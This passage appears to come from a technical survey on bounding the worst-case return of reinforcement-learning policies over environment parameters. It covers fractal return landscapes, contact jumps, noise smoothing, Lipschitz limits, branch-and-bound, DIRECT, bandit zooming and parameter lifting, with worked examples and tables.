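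*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) gives an example in which the exponent cannot be improved. A small change makes the example depend on an environment parameter $p$. The state $s$ is the position of a ball on a ridge, between −1 and 1, and the ball starts at the top, where $s=0$. A steady side wind $p$ pushes the ball, so $s'=1.1s+p$, cut off at −1 and 1. The reward is the ball's distance from the top, and $\gamma=0.99$.

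| Wind $p$ | Return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.000000001 | 15.9 |
| 0.000001 | 33.0 |
| 0.001 | 67.9 |
| 0.1 | 95.5 |

For the three smallest positive winds, the bound is within 2 per cent of these values. If $p$ ranges from −0.1 to 0.1 and we use 100 cells, each represented by its centre, the representatives nearest to zero are ±0.001. The worst return among the representatives is then 67.9, but the true worst return is 0. Reducing this error to 16 takes about 100 million cells. An odd number of cells would have put a representative at exactly zero, but normally we don't know where the dip is.

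The dip sharply lowers the worst-case score. But if every wind in the range is equally likely, the return is below 33 for only one wind in 100,000, so the average and the mean over the worst tenth barely change.

Wang and colleagues prove the same exponent for the return as a function of the starting state and of the policy's parameters. They measure growth by the maximal Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, the long-run average growth rate of a tiny gap between trajectories. The gap grows roughly like $e^{\lambda t}$, so $e^\lambda$ replaces $\alpha$ and the Hölder exponent is $\log(1/\gamma)/\lambda$. Since $\alpha$ bounds the worst single step, $e^\lambda$ is often much smaller than $\alpha$.

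The theorem extends to environment parameters if we append $p$ to the state and hold it constant. A difference in $p$ is then a difference in the starting state. The theorem's growth assumption must hold for this extended state, but $p$ itself does not grow.

The theorem guarantees only a minimum of smoothness, so a return with a large $\lambda$ can still be smooth. For example, Wang and colleagues note that a constant reward gives a smooth return however chaotic the motion. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) reaches the same threshold by another argument. It proves that for a bounded Lipschitz reward, the optimal value function is Hölder continuous in the state with any exponent $h\le1$ for which $\gamma\ell^h<1$, where $\ell$ is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. For $\ell>1$, this means any $h\le1$ below $\log(1/\gamma)/\log\ell$. The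 constant in its bound contains $1/(1-\gamma\ell^h)$, which for $\gamma=0.99$ and $\ell=1.1$ is 190 at $h=0.05$ and over 1,900 at $h=0.1$. A larger exponent therefore gives a better bound only when the cells are very small.

The return of an $H$-step episode always has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the constant grows as $\alpha^H$ without discounting and as $(\gamma\alpha)^H$ with it. At $\alpha=1.1$, $\alpha^H$ is about 14,000 for 100 steps and about $10^{41}$ for 1,000 steps, a common episode length in simulated robotics. The Lipschitz bound is useful only when $\delta$ is small enough that the gap stays below order one until the episode ends. At any larger $\delta$, the return is for practical purposes as rough as in the infinite-horizon problem.

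To estimate the Hölder exponent of the return, Wang and colleagues draw policy parameters from a narrow normal distribution around one point and measure how the variance of the return shrinks with the width of that distribution. On a log-log plot, a Lipschitz return gives a slope of at least 2. They found a slope of 1.98 for an inverted pendulum. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, they estimated an exponent of 0.43, even at a discount factor of only 0.9. Their networks had random weights, so these numbers do not describe trained policies. The same test works on environment parameters if we draw $p$ instead.

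*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found that the return became more irregular with longer episodes when the optimiser chose a torque for every time step, but that the optima looked almost spherical when it trained a policy network. Feedback can correct small disturbances that would grow under a fixed torque sequence. A plot that looks smooth can still miss roughness at a finer scale. For example, Wang and colleagues used steps of $10^{-7}$ in their plots for the acrobot.

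Narrow dips also matter to methods that replace the return with a learned estimate. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) argues that the loss for fitting a value network stays smooth in the network's weights even when the return is fractal. Fitting can therefore work well, but the fitted curve may miss a narrow dip. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) proposes learning the whole distribution of returns instead of its mean. Similarly, in a cell where the return is rough, the distribution of returns over random parameters would be more informative than the return at one representative parameter.

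### Contact and impact

When a foot hits the ground, its velocity changes almost instantly. *Explicit Lipschitz Value Estimation Enhances Policy Robustness Against Perturbation* (Chen, Liu and Katz, 2024) describes the dynamics and rewards of common control tasks as Lipschitz almost everywhere except at such impulses. A single jump in the state makes $L_{TS}$ infinite.

The effect on the return depends on the kind of contact. Suppose a ball falls to the floor and the simulator checks for contact only at the end of each time step. A tiny change in mass or drag can move the bounce from one step to the next. The ball's velocities in the two simulations are then opposite for one step, and afterwards its positions differ by roughly the distance it travels in one step. The return has a small jump at every parameter value where the bounce moves to a different step. A shorter time step shrinks these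 jumps, but smaller cells do not.

With other contacts, a small change in a parameter can alter the rest of the episode. A foot either clears a kerb or catches on it, and a parked robot either grips a slope or slides. A block on a 35-degree slope slips when the static friction coefficient is below $\tan 35°$, about 0.70. The return might be 20 for every coefficient below 0.70 and 100 above it.

Despite this large jump, the grid finds the worst return of 20 exactly as long as at least one representative lies below 0.70. It misses the worst return when a narrow bad region lies entirely between representatives, as could happen if the foot caught the kerb only for leg masses between 3.02 and 3.03.

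The average is safer still. If jumps occur only along a reasonably regular surface, the cells that the surface crosses have a total probability $s$ of order $\delta$, because the surface has one dimension fewer than $P$. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant away from the surface and $B$ the largest difference between returns. The rank-weighted score on cells then has an error of at most

$$L\,\delta+W(0)\,B\,s .$$

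Suppose returns lie between 20 and 100 and the crossed cells hold 5 per cent of the probability. The jump then contributes at most 4 to the error of the average, where $W(0)=1$, and at most 8 at $k=1$. For the worst tenth, where $W(0)=10$, it can contribute up to 40. The bound does not cover the pure worst case, which has no finite $W(0)$.

### Episodes that end on failure

Many simulated tasks end the episode when the robot falls, typically when its torso drops below a set height. This creates jumps in the return even if the physics is smooth.

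Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step while upright and $\gamma=0.99$. If its torso dips to just above the height limit at step 50 and recovers, its return can reach 100. With a slightly heavier torso, it dips just below the limit, the episode ends and the return is 39.5. A failure at step $\tau$ reduces the return by $\gamma^\tau/(1-\gamma)$, so earlier failures cause larger drops. Among parameters for which the robot falls, the return is piecewise constant. Each time the fall comes one step earlier, the return drops by a single discounted reward, about 0.6 in this example.

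A grid works well when the return changes in small steps, but it can miss a large drop confined to a narrow range of the parameter. Suppose the robot falls only in a band of width 0.01 and the cells have width 0.05. If the band is equally likely to be anywhere, it contains a cell's representative point with probability 0.2. With three parameters and the same widths in each, the probability is 0.008. If no representative point lies in the failure region, the worst return found on the grid is 100 instead of 39.5.

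Letting the episode continue removes this kind of jump. A robot that dips briefly below the limit then loses only a little reward, provided the reward falls gradually with height. However, the simulator spends time on robots that are lying on the floor. The new objective also no longer treats a brief dip as a failure, so it is the wrong objective if the limit represents real damage.

### How noise smooths the return

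Random disturbances turn a sharp threshold into a gradual change in probability. Suppose a robot earns 100 if it clears a kerb and 20 if it trips. Its clearance is $p-0.7$ plus a normally distributed disturbance with standard deviation $\sigma$, so its expected return is

$$J(p)=20+80\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{p-0.7}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The steepest slope is $80/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about $32/\sigma$. For an error of 5 on the range from 0 to 1, we need 32 cells when $\sigma=0.1$ and 160 when $\sigma=0.02$. Without noise, no number of cells gives a guarantee.

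If there is noise in the dynamics at every step, the earlier total variation bound applies, provided that the noise acts in every direction in which the parameter moves the state. However, the constant $L_{TV}$ can be infinite when the parameter determines within a single step whether a contact grips or slips. For a state exactly at the threshold, a tiny change in friction moves the next state a long way, and noise added afterwards does not make the two next-state distributions overlap. This one state is enough to make $L_{TV}$ infinite, because the constant is a maximum over all states. The expected return can still be Lipschitz if earlier noise spreads the states out, since the robot then reaches the narrow set of affected states with a probability proportional to $\delta$.

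Noise in the actions has a similar effect. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, show that training with normally distributed action noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ amounts to blurring the action values. A ripple with wavelength $w$ keeps a fraction $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/w^2}$ of its height. At $\sigma=0.005$, a ripple of wavelength 0.01 almost disappears, while one of wavelength 0.1 keeps 95 per cent of its height. Blurring also removes real features. In their hopper-standing task, training failed with too little noise because the objective stayed rough, and with too much because the noise erased the optimal solution.

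A score computed with added noise measures how the robot performs with that noise. If the real robot is nearly deterministic, the smoothed objective can hide the drop in return that the engineer wanted to find, and reducing the noise makes the objective rough again. Action noise may also leave some directions of the state unperturbed, because a robot usually has fewer motors than state variables.

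### What continuity alone guarantees

The first theorem of You and colleagues assumes only continuity in $p$ and needs no condition on $\gamma\alpha$. For large enough $H$, the rewards after step $H$ can change the return by at most $\varepsilon/2$. The first $H$ steps combine finitely many continuous functions, so a small enough change in $p$ alters their rewards by less than $\varepsilon/2$ in total. On a closed and bounded set, the same bound $\delta$ on the change in $p$ works for every $p$. Le Lan and colleagues similarly find that value functions inherit continuity in the state from the dynamics, rewards and policy without a discount condition, but need one to inherit the Lipschitz property.

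The theorem gives no formula for $\delta$, and doubling the number of cells until the score settles is not a safe substitute. In the ridge example, going from 100 to 200 cells lowers the worst score from 67.9 to 63.3. This 7 per cent drop could be mistaken for convergence, but the true value is 0, and each further doubling again lowers the score by only about 7 per cent. With hard contacts or termination on failure, the return may not even be continuous in the parameter, in which case the theorem does not apply.

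### Limiting the policy's Lipschitz constant

Keeping $L_\pi$ below a fixed limit throughout training requires an upper bound on the policy network's Lipschitz constant. A simple bound is the product of the largest stretching factors (spectral norms) of its weight matrices, provided the activation functions have slopes of at most 1. Three layers, each with a norm of 2, give a bound of 8. The true constant can be much smaller, because the layers rarely stretch the same direction. Chen and colleagues point out that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

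Spectral normalisation enforces the simple bound by dividing each weight matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm. Semidefinite programming can give a tighter bound by treating all the layers together, but it takes a lot of computation for large networks. LipsNet, a policy network from 2023, rescales its output using the size of its gradient and a learned factor, so the Lipschitz limit can vary with the state.

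A strict smoothness limit on the policy can exclude the best one. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) describes problems where the control enters linearly and has no quadratic cost. The optimal policy then typically switches abruptly between extreme actions. The value function has kinks where the policy switches but can still be locally Lipschitz, so a smooth return does not require a smooth policy. The paper constructs test problems with a known kink and a known, possibly discontinuous, optimal policy. These could be used to measure exactly how much a smoothness limit reduces performance.

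A low limit on $L_\pi$ can even make the return rougher, because it can rule out the strong feedback that keeps nearby trajectories together. For example, the unstable system $s'=1.1s+0.1a$ with the controller $a=-ks$ has the closed-loop constant $\alpha=|1.1-0.1k|$, which is 0.6 for $k=5$. If $L_\pi=|k|$ can be at most 0.5, the smallest possible $\alpha$ is 1.05, and $\gamma\alpha$ is above 1 at $\gamma=0.99$.

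Chen and colleagues apply the smoothness penalty to the value network, which estimates future returns, and report better robustness on several control benchmarks. They warn that too strong a penalty harms the main training objective. A smooth value network does not bound the sensitivity of the true return, so this method can improve a policy but cannot justify a cell size.

### Measuring and penalising the closed loop

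Measuring how fast trajectories separate under the trained policy is more direct. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) does this by adding perturbations of size $10^{-4}$ to the state, following them for 1,000 steps and averaging their growth rates. The perturbations are rescaled every ten steps so that they stay small.

With no actions, the maximal Lyapunov exponent was zero in all seven simulated tasks. Policies trained with two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3, produced stable motion on the three simple tasks, but the policies from every algorithm produced chaotic motion on the walking and running tasks. In one walking task, changing the initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different motion after 50 steps.

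Young and Pugeault then added a penalty to Dreamer V3, an algorithm that trains its policy on trajectories predicted by a learned model. The penalty is the spread among three predictions from the same starting point. Each pair in the table gives the result without the penalty, then with it. The last column gives $1/\kappa$, calculated from their exponents at their discount factor of 0.99. If the bound is tight, the number of cells needed for $d$ parameters grows like $\varepsilon^{-d/\kappa}$.

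| Task | Total reward | Lyapunov exponent | $1/\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 869.5 / 880.5 | 0.0326 / −0.0275 | 3.2 / 1 |
| Cartpole Balance | 978.6 / 970.5 | 0.0249 / 0.0231 | 2.5 / 2.3 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 781.4 / 866.4 | 0.0149 / 0.0235 | 1.5 / 2.3 |
| Walker Stand | 973.0 / 961.6 | 0.1688 / 0.0654 | 16.8 / 6.5 |
| Walker Walk | 948.6 / 950.7 | 0.1614 / 0.1405 | 16.1 / 14.0 |
| Walker Run | 646.3 / 698.4 | 0.1345 / 0.1106 | 13.4 / 11.0 |
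| Cheetah Run | 737.7 / 675.2 | 0.0337 / 0.0283 | 3.4 / 2.8 |

The Lipschitz threshold is $-\log 0.99$, about 0.01, and all seven policies trained without the penalty have exponents above it. The penalty lowers the exponent on six tasks and raises it on Cartpole Swingup, but only Pointmass falls below the threshold. The penalty reduces reward most on Cheetah Run, by about 8 per cent. Each entry is based on only three training runs, so the smaller differences in reward may be due to chance.

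When Young and Pugeault added noise to the observations, the penalised policies did significantly better than ordinary Dreamer V3 on four of six tasks and about as well on the other two, Walker Stand and Cheetah Run. The exponent had fallen most on Walker Stand, so the largest reduction brought no clear gain under noise. Young and Pugeault did not vary masses or friction, so the experiment shows robustness to sensor noise but not to changes in environment parameters.

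A measured exponent is an average over the tested starting states at one setting of the physics. It can show that a Lipschitz bound is implausible, but it can't prove that one holds for all of $P$.

### Changing the cells or the discount factor

If we know where the return jumps, we can place cell boundaries there. In the slope example, a boundary at a friction of 0.70 separates gripping from slipping, and the Lipschitz bound holds again within each cell. With one parameter, this boundary adds at most one cell. With several parameters, the boundary is a surface that may cut through many cells, and each piece needs its own representative.

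This works when the physics fixes the boundaries in advance. But the parameter values at which a robot trips or falls also depend on its policy, so those boundaries move with every update, and the initial partition can be wrong by the end of training.

Lowering the discount factor makes the return smoother without changing the cells. At $\alpha=1.1$, reducing $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.9 brings $\gamma\alpha$ down to 0.99 and restores a finite $L_J$. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their hopper experiments, where the objective along one direction in policy space was almost a straight line at $\gamma=0.8$, began to look rough at 0.9 and was extremely rough at 0.99. But at $\gamma=0.9$ the weights on future rewards add up to 10 instead of 100, so a fall 50 steps ahead has little effect on the return.

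## Can the partition be refined only where the worst case may lie?

Even when $L_J$ is finite, a uniform grid uses most of its rollouts on environments that are clearly not the worst. If a cell's representative has a return far enough above the lowest found so far, the Lipschitz bound rules out the worst case everywhere in that cell, so dividing it further is wasteful. Branch-and-bound search discards such cells and splits only the others.

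### Branch and bound for a fixed policy

Let $r_j$ be the radius of cell $j$, the largest distance from its representative $p_j$ to any other point of the cell. Everywhere in the cell,

$$J(\pi,p)\ \ge\ J(\pi,p_j)-L_J\,r_j .$$

The right-hand side is the cell's lower bound. Let $m$ be the lowest return found at any representative so far. The worst-case return is at most $m$, so the worst case cannot lie in a cell whose lower bound is above $m$.

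For example, let $P=[0,1]$ and $L_J=10$, and divide $P$ into ten equal cells with their midpoints as representatives. Each cell has radius 0.05, so each lower bound is 0.5 below the midpoint's return.

| Cell | Return at midpoint | Lower bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 8.0 | 7.5 | discard |
| 0.1–0.2 | 7.6 | 7.1 | discard |
| 0.2–0.3 | 7.1 | 6.6 | discard |
| 0.3–0.4 | 6.4 | 5.9 | discard |
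| 0.4–0.5 | 5.9 | 5.4 | split |
| 0.5–0.6 | 5.6 | 5.1 | split |
| 0.6–0.7 | 5.8 | 5.3 | split |
| 0.7–0.8 | 6.3 | 5.8 | discard |
| 0.8–0.9 | 6.9 | 6.4 | discard |
| 0.9–1.0 | 7.4 | 6.9 | discard |

Only three cells have a lower bound below 5.6, the lowest return found. The worst case therefore lies between 5.1 and 5.6. Halving the three cells gives six new ones with a radius of 0.025, whose lower bounds are 0.25 below their returns. Suppose the tests give these values:

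| Cell | Return at midpoint | Lower bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40–0.45 | 6.00 | 5.75 | discard |
| 0.45–0.50 | 5.80 | 5.55 | discard |
| 0.50–0.55 | 5.65 | 5.40 | split |
| 0.55–0.60 | 5.50 | 5.25 | split |
| 0.60–0.65 | 5.65 | 5.40 | split |
| 0.65–0.70 | 5.95 | 5.70 | discard |

The worst case now lies between 5.25 and 5.5. The search has used 16 tests, and a uniform grid with cells this small would need 20. The saving grows with further rounds. If three cells remain after every round, five rounds of splitting narrow the gap to 0.016 with 40 tests in total, compared with 320 for the uniform grid.

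For the worst-case objective, a program can discard cells that cannot contain the lowest return, because only that return counts. For CVaR, it can leave a cell undivided if the lower bound on the cell's return is above every possible value of the cut-off for the worst fraction $\beta$, since the cell then has no weight. The rank-weighted score with $W(x)=(k+1)(1-x)^k$ gives some weight to almost every environment, so the program cannot drop any cell, but it can use larger cells where the weight is small.

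### Piyavskii–Shubert: combining all the tests

Branch and bound compares each point only with the representative of its own cell. Piyavskii and Shubert published an algorithm in 1972 that uses every test at every point. The best lower bound that the tests $p_1,\dots,p_n$ allow is

$$\max_i\big\{J(\pi,p_i)-L_J\,\|p-p_i\|\big\},$$

and the algorithm runs its next test where this bound is lowest. After the first ten tests in the example, the lowest point is at $p=0.59$, where the bounds from 0.55 and 0.65 cross at a height of 5.2. The worst case is therefore at least 5.2, slightly better than the 5.1 from the cells.

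Finding the lowest point is easy on a line but hard in many dimensions. *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2020) relates it to computing a Voronoi diagram, which takes time exponential in the dimension. Dividing the space into cells avoids this computation. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) analyses a version of branch and bound that always splits the cell with the most promising bound. Its running time for $n$ tests, excluding the tests themselves, is of order $n\log n$.

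Bouttier and colleagues also weaken the Lipschitz assumption. Translated to a search for the lowest return, their condition is

$$J(\pi,p)\le J(\pi,p^*)+L\,\|p-p^*\|\quad\text{for all }p,$$

for at least one worst parameter $p^*$. This is enough for branch and bound, because it keeps the cell that contains $p^*$ from being discarded. Many jumps then do no harm. In the earlier example of the block on a slope, the return is 20 for friction below 0.70 and 100 above it. On the range from 0.5 to 1.1, the condition holds with $p^*=0.5$ and $L=80/0.2=400$, even though the return has no finite Lipschitz constant. A narrow dip still breaks it, because the return rises too steeply right next to the worst parameter.

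### The cost depends on how many parameters are nearly the worst

Suppose all the cells in a round have radius $r$. The lowest return found is at most $L_Jr$ above the worst case, and a surviving cell's representative is at most another $L_Jr$ above that, so every surviving representative has a return within $2L_Jr$ of the worst case. The number of surviving cells depends on the volume of these near-worst parameters, not on the volume of $P$.

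If the return rises at a steady rate in every direction from a single worst parameter, the near-worst region shrinks as fast as the cells, so the number of surviving cells stays roughly constant and the number of tests grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Around a smooth minimum, the region shrinks more slowly, with a width proportional to $\sqrt r$, and the number of tests grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^{d/2}$. A uniform grid achieves the same rate at a smooth interior minimum, but only if the engineer knows a bound on the second derivatives in advance, whereas branch and bound needs only $L_J$.

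Bachoc and colleagues give one formula for all shapes. Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, the number of tests needed to find the worst return and prove it correct to within $\varepsilon$ is

$$\int_P\frac{dp}{\big(J(\pi,p)-J_{\min}+\varepsilon\big)^d},$$

where $J_{\min}$ is the worst return. Branch and bound achieves this, and no method can do much better, provided that the assumed Lipschitz constant is not too close to the true one. Parameters with returns far above the minimum contribute almost nothing to the integral. With one parameter on $[0,1]$ and the worst case at 0.5, its values are as follows.

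| Return above the worst case | $\varepsilon=0.01$ | $\varepsilon=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| $5\,\lvert p-0.5\rvert$ | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| $5\,(p-0.5)^2$ | 13 | 44 |
| 0 everywhere | 100 | 1,000 |

Robust training tends to produce the case in the bottom row, because it raises the lowest returns, sometimes by lowering the highest, and so flattens the return across environments. Engineers often want a policy that does equally well in every environment, but such a policy takes the most computation to certify. A single test in any environment finds its worst return, but proving that no other environment gives a lower one requires a full grid. Branch and bound is therefore likely to save less computation as training succeeds.

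In high dimension, the search also needs many cells before it can discard any. If returns differ by at most $B$ across $P$, the search cannot discard a cell until its radius $r$ satisfies $L_Jr<B$. With $L_J=400$ and $B=100$, $r$ must be below 0.25. If $P$ is the unit cube, nine equal cells are enough with two parameters. With seven, cubes of this radius have edges below 0.19, so the search needs $6^7=279{,}936$ cells.

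### DIRECT: searching without a constant

DIRECT, short for "dividing rectangles", works without a known Lipschitz constant. It splits a cell if some constant $K>0$ would give that cell the lowest bound. Suppose it starts from the ten cells in the example and splits 0.5–0.6 into thirds, and the lowest return among these thirds is 5.5. Each third has radius 0.0167, so the one with the lowest return has the bound $5.5-0.0167K$. Among the remaining large cells, 0.6–0.7 has the lowest bound, $5.8-0.05K$. The small cell's bound is lower when $K<9$ and the large cell's is lower when $K>9$, so DIRECT splits both. It therefore explores large, little-tested cells while also refining around the lowest return.

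*The DIRECT algorithm* (Jones and Martins, 2020) reviews 25 years of experience with the method and describes it as simple, deterministic and usually effective with up to six variables. That would be enough for two or three physical parameters, but not for a robot with a separate mass and friction for every limb.

DIRECT can search without a Lipschitz constant, but guaranteeing its error requires one, because no method can guarantee its error without some limit on how steeply the objective changes. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bounds DIRECT's error by a term proportional to the cell diameter, under an explicit Lipschitz assumption.

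They also run DIRECT on a polynomial approximation of the function, which is quick to evaluate and is fitted to sampled parameter values. With a chosen confidence, the approximation is accurate to within a known margin on all but a small fraction of the parameter set. On 2,997 benchmarks, DIRECT solved fewer problems than their existing optimiser, but on the problems that both solved, DIRECT was usually faster and often found slightly better values. A narrow failure region can lie entirely inside the fraction where the approximation may be inaccurate, so Chi and colleagues need an additional assumption about where it is accurate to guarantee the worst case.

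### Noisy returns and zooming

With estimated returns, each lower bound also has to allow for sampling error. If every estimate is within $\eta$ of the true return, a cell can be discarded only when its estimate minus $(L_Jr_j+\eta)$ is above the lowest estimate plus $\eta$. In the ten-cell example, $\eta$ can be as large as 0.95 for the cell 0.0–0.1, but only 0.1 for 0.7–0.8. If the standard deviation between rollouts is 2 and $\eta$ is twice the standard error, discarding 0.0–0.1 takes 18 rollouts and discarding 0.7–0.8 takes 1,600. Splitting 0.7–0.8 in half reduces this to about 316 rollouts per half if both halves have returns near 6.3, because the Lipschitz allowance falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

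Research on bandits studies how to allocate noisy tests in this way. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and receives a random reward. In a search for the worst environment, each parameter is an arm, and a lower return counts as a higher reward. The zooming algorithm in *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (2013) keeps a list of arms to test. Each arm on the list covers the arms within a distance equal to the margin of error of its estimate. As an arm is tested more, this distance shrinks, and the algorithm adds new arms in the gaps. Because the algorithm mostly tests arms that could still be the best, the list becomes dense only where the worst case may lie.

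Its cost depends on the zooming dimension $d_z$. Take all the arms whose rewards fall short of the best by between $r$ and $2r$, and cover them with sets whose diameter is proportional to $r$. If the number of sets needed grows no faster than $r^{-d_z}$, and $d_z$ is the smallest exponent for which this is true, then $d_z$ is the zooming dimension. As *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out, it is never larger than the ordinary covering dimension and may be much smaller. After $t$ tests, the total shortfall of the zooming algorithm, called its regret, is at most of order

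$$t^{(d_z+1)/(d_z+2)},$$

ignoring logarithms. The average shortfall per test is then of order $t^{-1/(d_z+2)}$, so reaching $\varepsilon$ takes about $(1/\varepsilon)^{d_z+2}$ rollouts. The algorithm does not need to know $d_z$.

The uniform grid needed about $(1/\varepsilon)^{d+2}$ rollouts. At a smooth minimum $d_z$ is $d/2$, so with seven parameters the exponent falls from 9 to 5.5, and halving the error multiplies the number of rollouts by about 45 instead of 512. The advantage disappears if $d_z$ is as large as $d$. Bouttier and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for a noisy version of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm.

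### Parameter lifting: bounding a whole cell from the model

All these searches test one parameter setting at a time and rely on a Lipschitz condition to bound the objective over the rest of the cell. If the model is explicit enough, a program can bound the objective over the whole cell directly. A parametric Markov chain has finitely many states, and its transition probabilities are formulas in the parameters. A decision process with such formulas becomes a parametric Markov chain once the policy is fixed.

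*Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*, by Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues (2016), introduced a method called parameter lifting for these models. It lets the parameters take different values at different states, each within the cell's range. If every formula is linear in each parameter separately, only the two ends of each range matter. The problem then becomes a choice between those ends at each state, and standard software for Markov decision processes can find the worst combination. If the bound is not good enough, the method splits the cell.

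Heck, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Parameter Lifting*, give an example in which a chain reaches a target state with probability $p(1-p)q$, where $p$ lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and $q$ between 0.6 and 0.7. The aim is to prove that this probability is always below 20 per cent. Its true maximum is 17.5 per cent, at $p=0.5$ and $q=0.7$. Lifting allows $p=0.6$ at the first step and $p=0.3$ at the second, which gives a bound of $0.6\times0.7\times0.7$, or 29.4 per cent, so the first check is inconclusive. The range of $p$ is then split at 0.4. The lower piece has a bound of 19.6 per cent and needs no further splitting. The upper piece has a bound of 25.2 per cent, which is still too high, but cutting it at 0.47 and 0.53 gives three pieces with bounds below 19.8 per cent, which completes the proof.

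This relaxation is the rectangular adversary confined to one cell. In the earlier example of the ramp and the flat, the unconfined adversary lowered the robot's total from 10 to 0. If the rewards there are $10p$ and $10(1-p)$, with friction $p$ rescaled to $[0,1]$, an adversary confined to a cell of width 0.1 can only lower the total to 9. Splitting the cells therefore gradually restores the coupling between states, while dynamic programming still solves the problem within each cell.

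Quatmann and colleagues ran their program until it had classified at least 95 per cent of the parameter space as meeting or violating a given requirement. They used a single processor core with a limit of one hour. Each time below is from the faster of their two settings.

| Model | Parameters | States | Regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity protocol | 2 | 45.4 million | 119 | 2,935 s |
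| Retransmission protocol | 2 | 20,744 | 195 | 8 s |
| Retransmission protocol | 4 | 20,744 | not finished | over 1 hour |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 2 | 379 | 162 | under 1 s |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 4 | 379 | 621,175 | 917 s |

Millions of states were manageable, but two extra parameters multiplied the number of regions for the vehicle by nearly 4,000. The main cause was the need to trace the boundary between passing and failing parameters, not the relaxation itself. In a separate test with 625 equal regions and no splitting, about 41 per cent of the regions for the four-parameter retransmission protocol contained both passing and failing values, and only 0.8 per cent remained unexplained. An engineer who only wants to prove that a policy's return never falls below a certain level has no such boundary to trace if the claim is true.

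Heck and colleagues test this easier task by finding a candidate for the extreme value with gradient descent, then using lifting to prove that nothing in the region beats it by more than a tolerance, as small as $10^{-5}$. They also transform the chain first to merge steps that depend on the same parameter. In the small example, $p(1-p)$ becomes a single probability between 0.21 and 0.25, and the first check gives exactly 17.5 per cent with no splitting. On one benchmark with 100 parameters, the transformed chain needed one region and two seconds, while without the transformation even the five-parameter version timed out after an hour. Such gains depend on the structure of the model. Without the transformation, the generalised method takes on average 1.46 times as long as standard lifting, but it accepts a wider class of formulas and regions.

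*Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022), a survey, recommends standard lifting when the dependencies between states have little influence or there are at most about 15 parameters. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) converts systems with a time limit to discrete steps, then applies lifting. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) uses a proof method other than lifting on each box of parameters, but also splits boxes until it has decided a chosen share of the volume. If that share is below 100 per cent, the result does not bound the worst case, which may lie in the undecided remainder.

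Refining the partition this way is difficult for most robots because a physics simulator with continuous states does not supply a finite list of states with a formula for each transition. Replacing the simulator with such a finite model introduces another approximation error. Verification of neural network policies uses a similar method, but splits regions of states instead of environment parameters. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that this can take exponentially many checks in the worst case.

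### Reopening cells as the policy changes

So far the policy has been fixed. During training it changes, and a cell discarded under one policy may contain the worst case under the next, so the program needs a rule for when to test discarded cells again.

Let $\ell_j$ be the lower bound of cell $j$ when the program last tested it, under policy $\pi_0$. Suppose that moving from $\pi_0$ to the current policy $\pi$ changes the return by at most $D_j$ in every environment. Then, throughout the cell,

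$$J(\pi,p)\ \ge\ J(\pi_0,p)-D_j\ \ge\ \ell_j-D_j .$$

Let $m$ be the lowest return of the current policy at the representatives still in use. The cell can stay closed as long as

$$D_j\ \le\ \ell_j-m .$$

The right-hand side is the cell's margin. Training can use up this margin by lowering the return in the closed cell, which $D_j$ accounts for, or by raising $m$. The cell must therefore reopen once the policy has improved enough elsewhere, even if nothing changes inside it.

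In the ten-cell example, suppose each update changes every return by at most 0.05 and training raises the lowest return by the full 0.05 each time. Margins then shrink by 0.1 per update. The 0.2 margin of the cell 0.7–0.8 lasts two updates, and the 0.3 margin of the cell 0.3–0.4 lasts three. The cell 0.0–0.1 can stay closed for 19 updates.

The difficulty is to find a valid $D_j$. If the two policies' action distributions differ by at most $\tau$ in total variation at every state, we can pair the runs as in the earlier total variation argument. The probability that they have separated by the reward at step $t$ is at most $(t+1)\tau$, so with reward range $\rho$,

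$$D_j=\frac{\rho\,\tau}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=1$, returns can differ by at most 100, but a policy change of only $\tau=0.001$ gives $D_j=10$. A common PPO setting discourages changes of more than 20 per cent in an action's probability, which corresponds to a $\tau$ of up to 0.1 and a $D_j$ of up to 1,000. Because 1,000 exceeds the largest possible difference in returns, one update could reopen every cell under this bound.

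For deterministic policies whose actions differ by at most $h$ at every state, the Wasserstein argument gives

$$D_j=\left[\frac{L_{RA}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,(L_{RS}+L_{RA}L_\pi)\,L_{TA}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma\alpha)}\right]h .$$

This is the formula for $L_J$ with the effect of the action in place of the effect of the parameter. It needs $\gamma\alpha<1$, as before.

Both bounds require a limit on how much the policy changes at every state. PPO limits the change only at states in its training batches, which no longer include rollouts from a cell once it is closed. The policy may therefore change most in the situations that the program has stopped testing. A practical alternative is to measure how much returns change in the open cells and multiply by a safety factor, but this gives up the guarantee.

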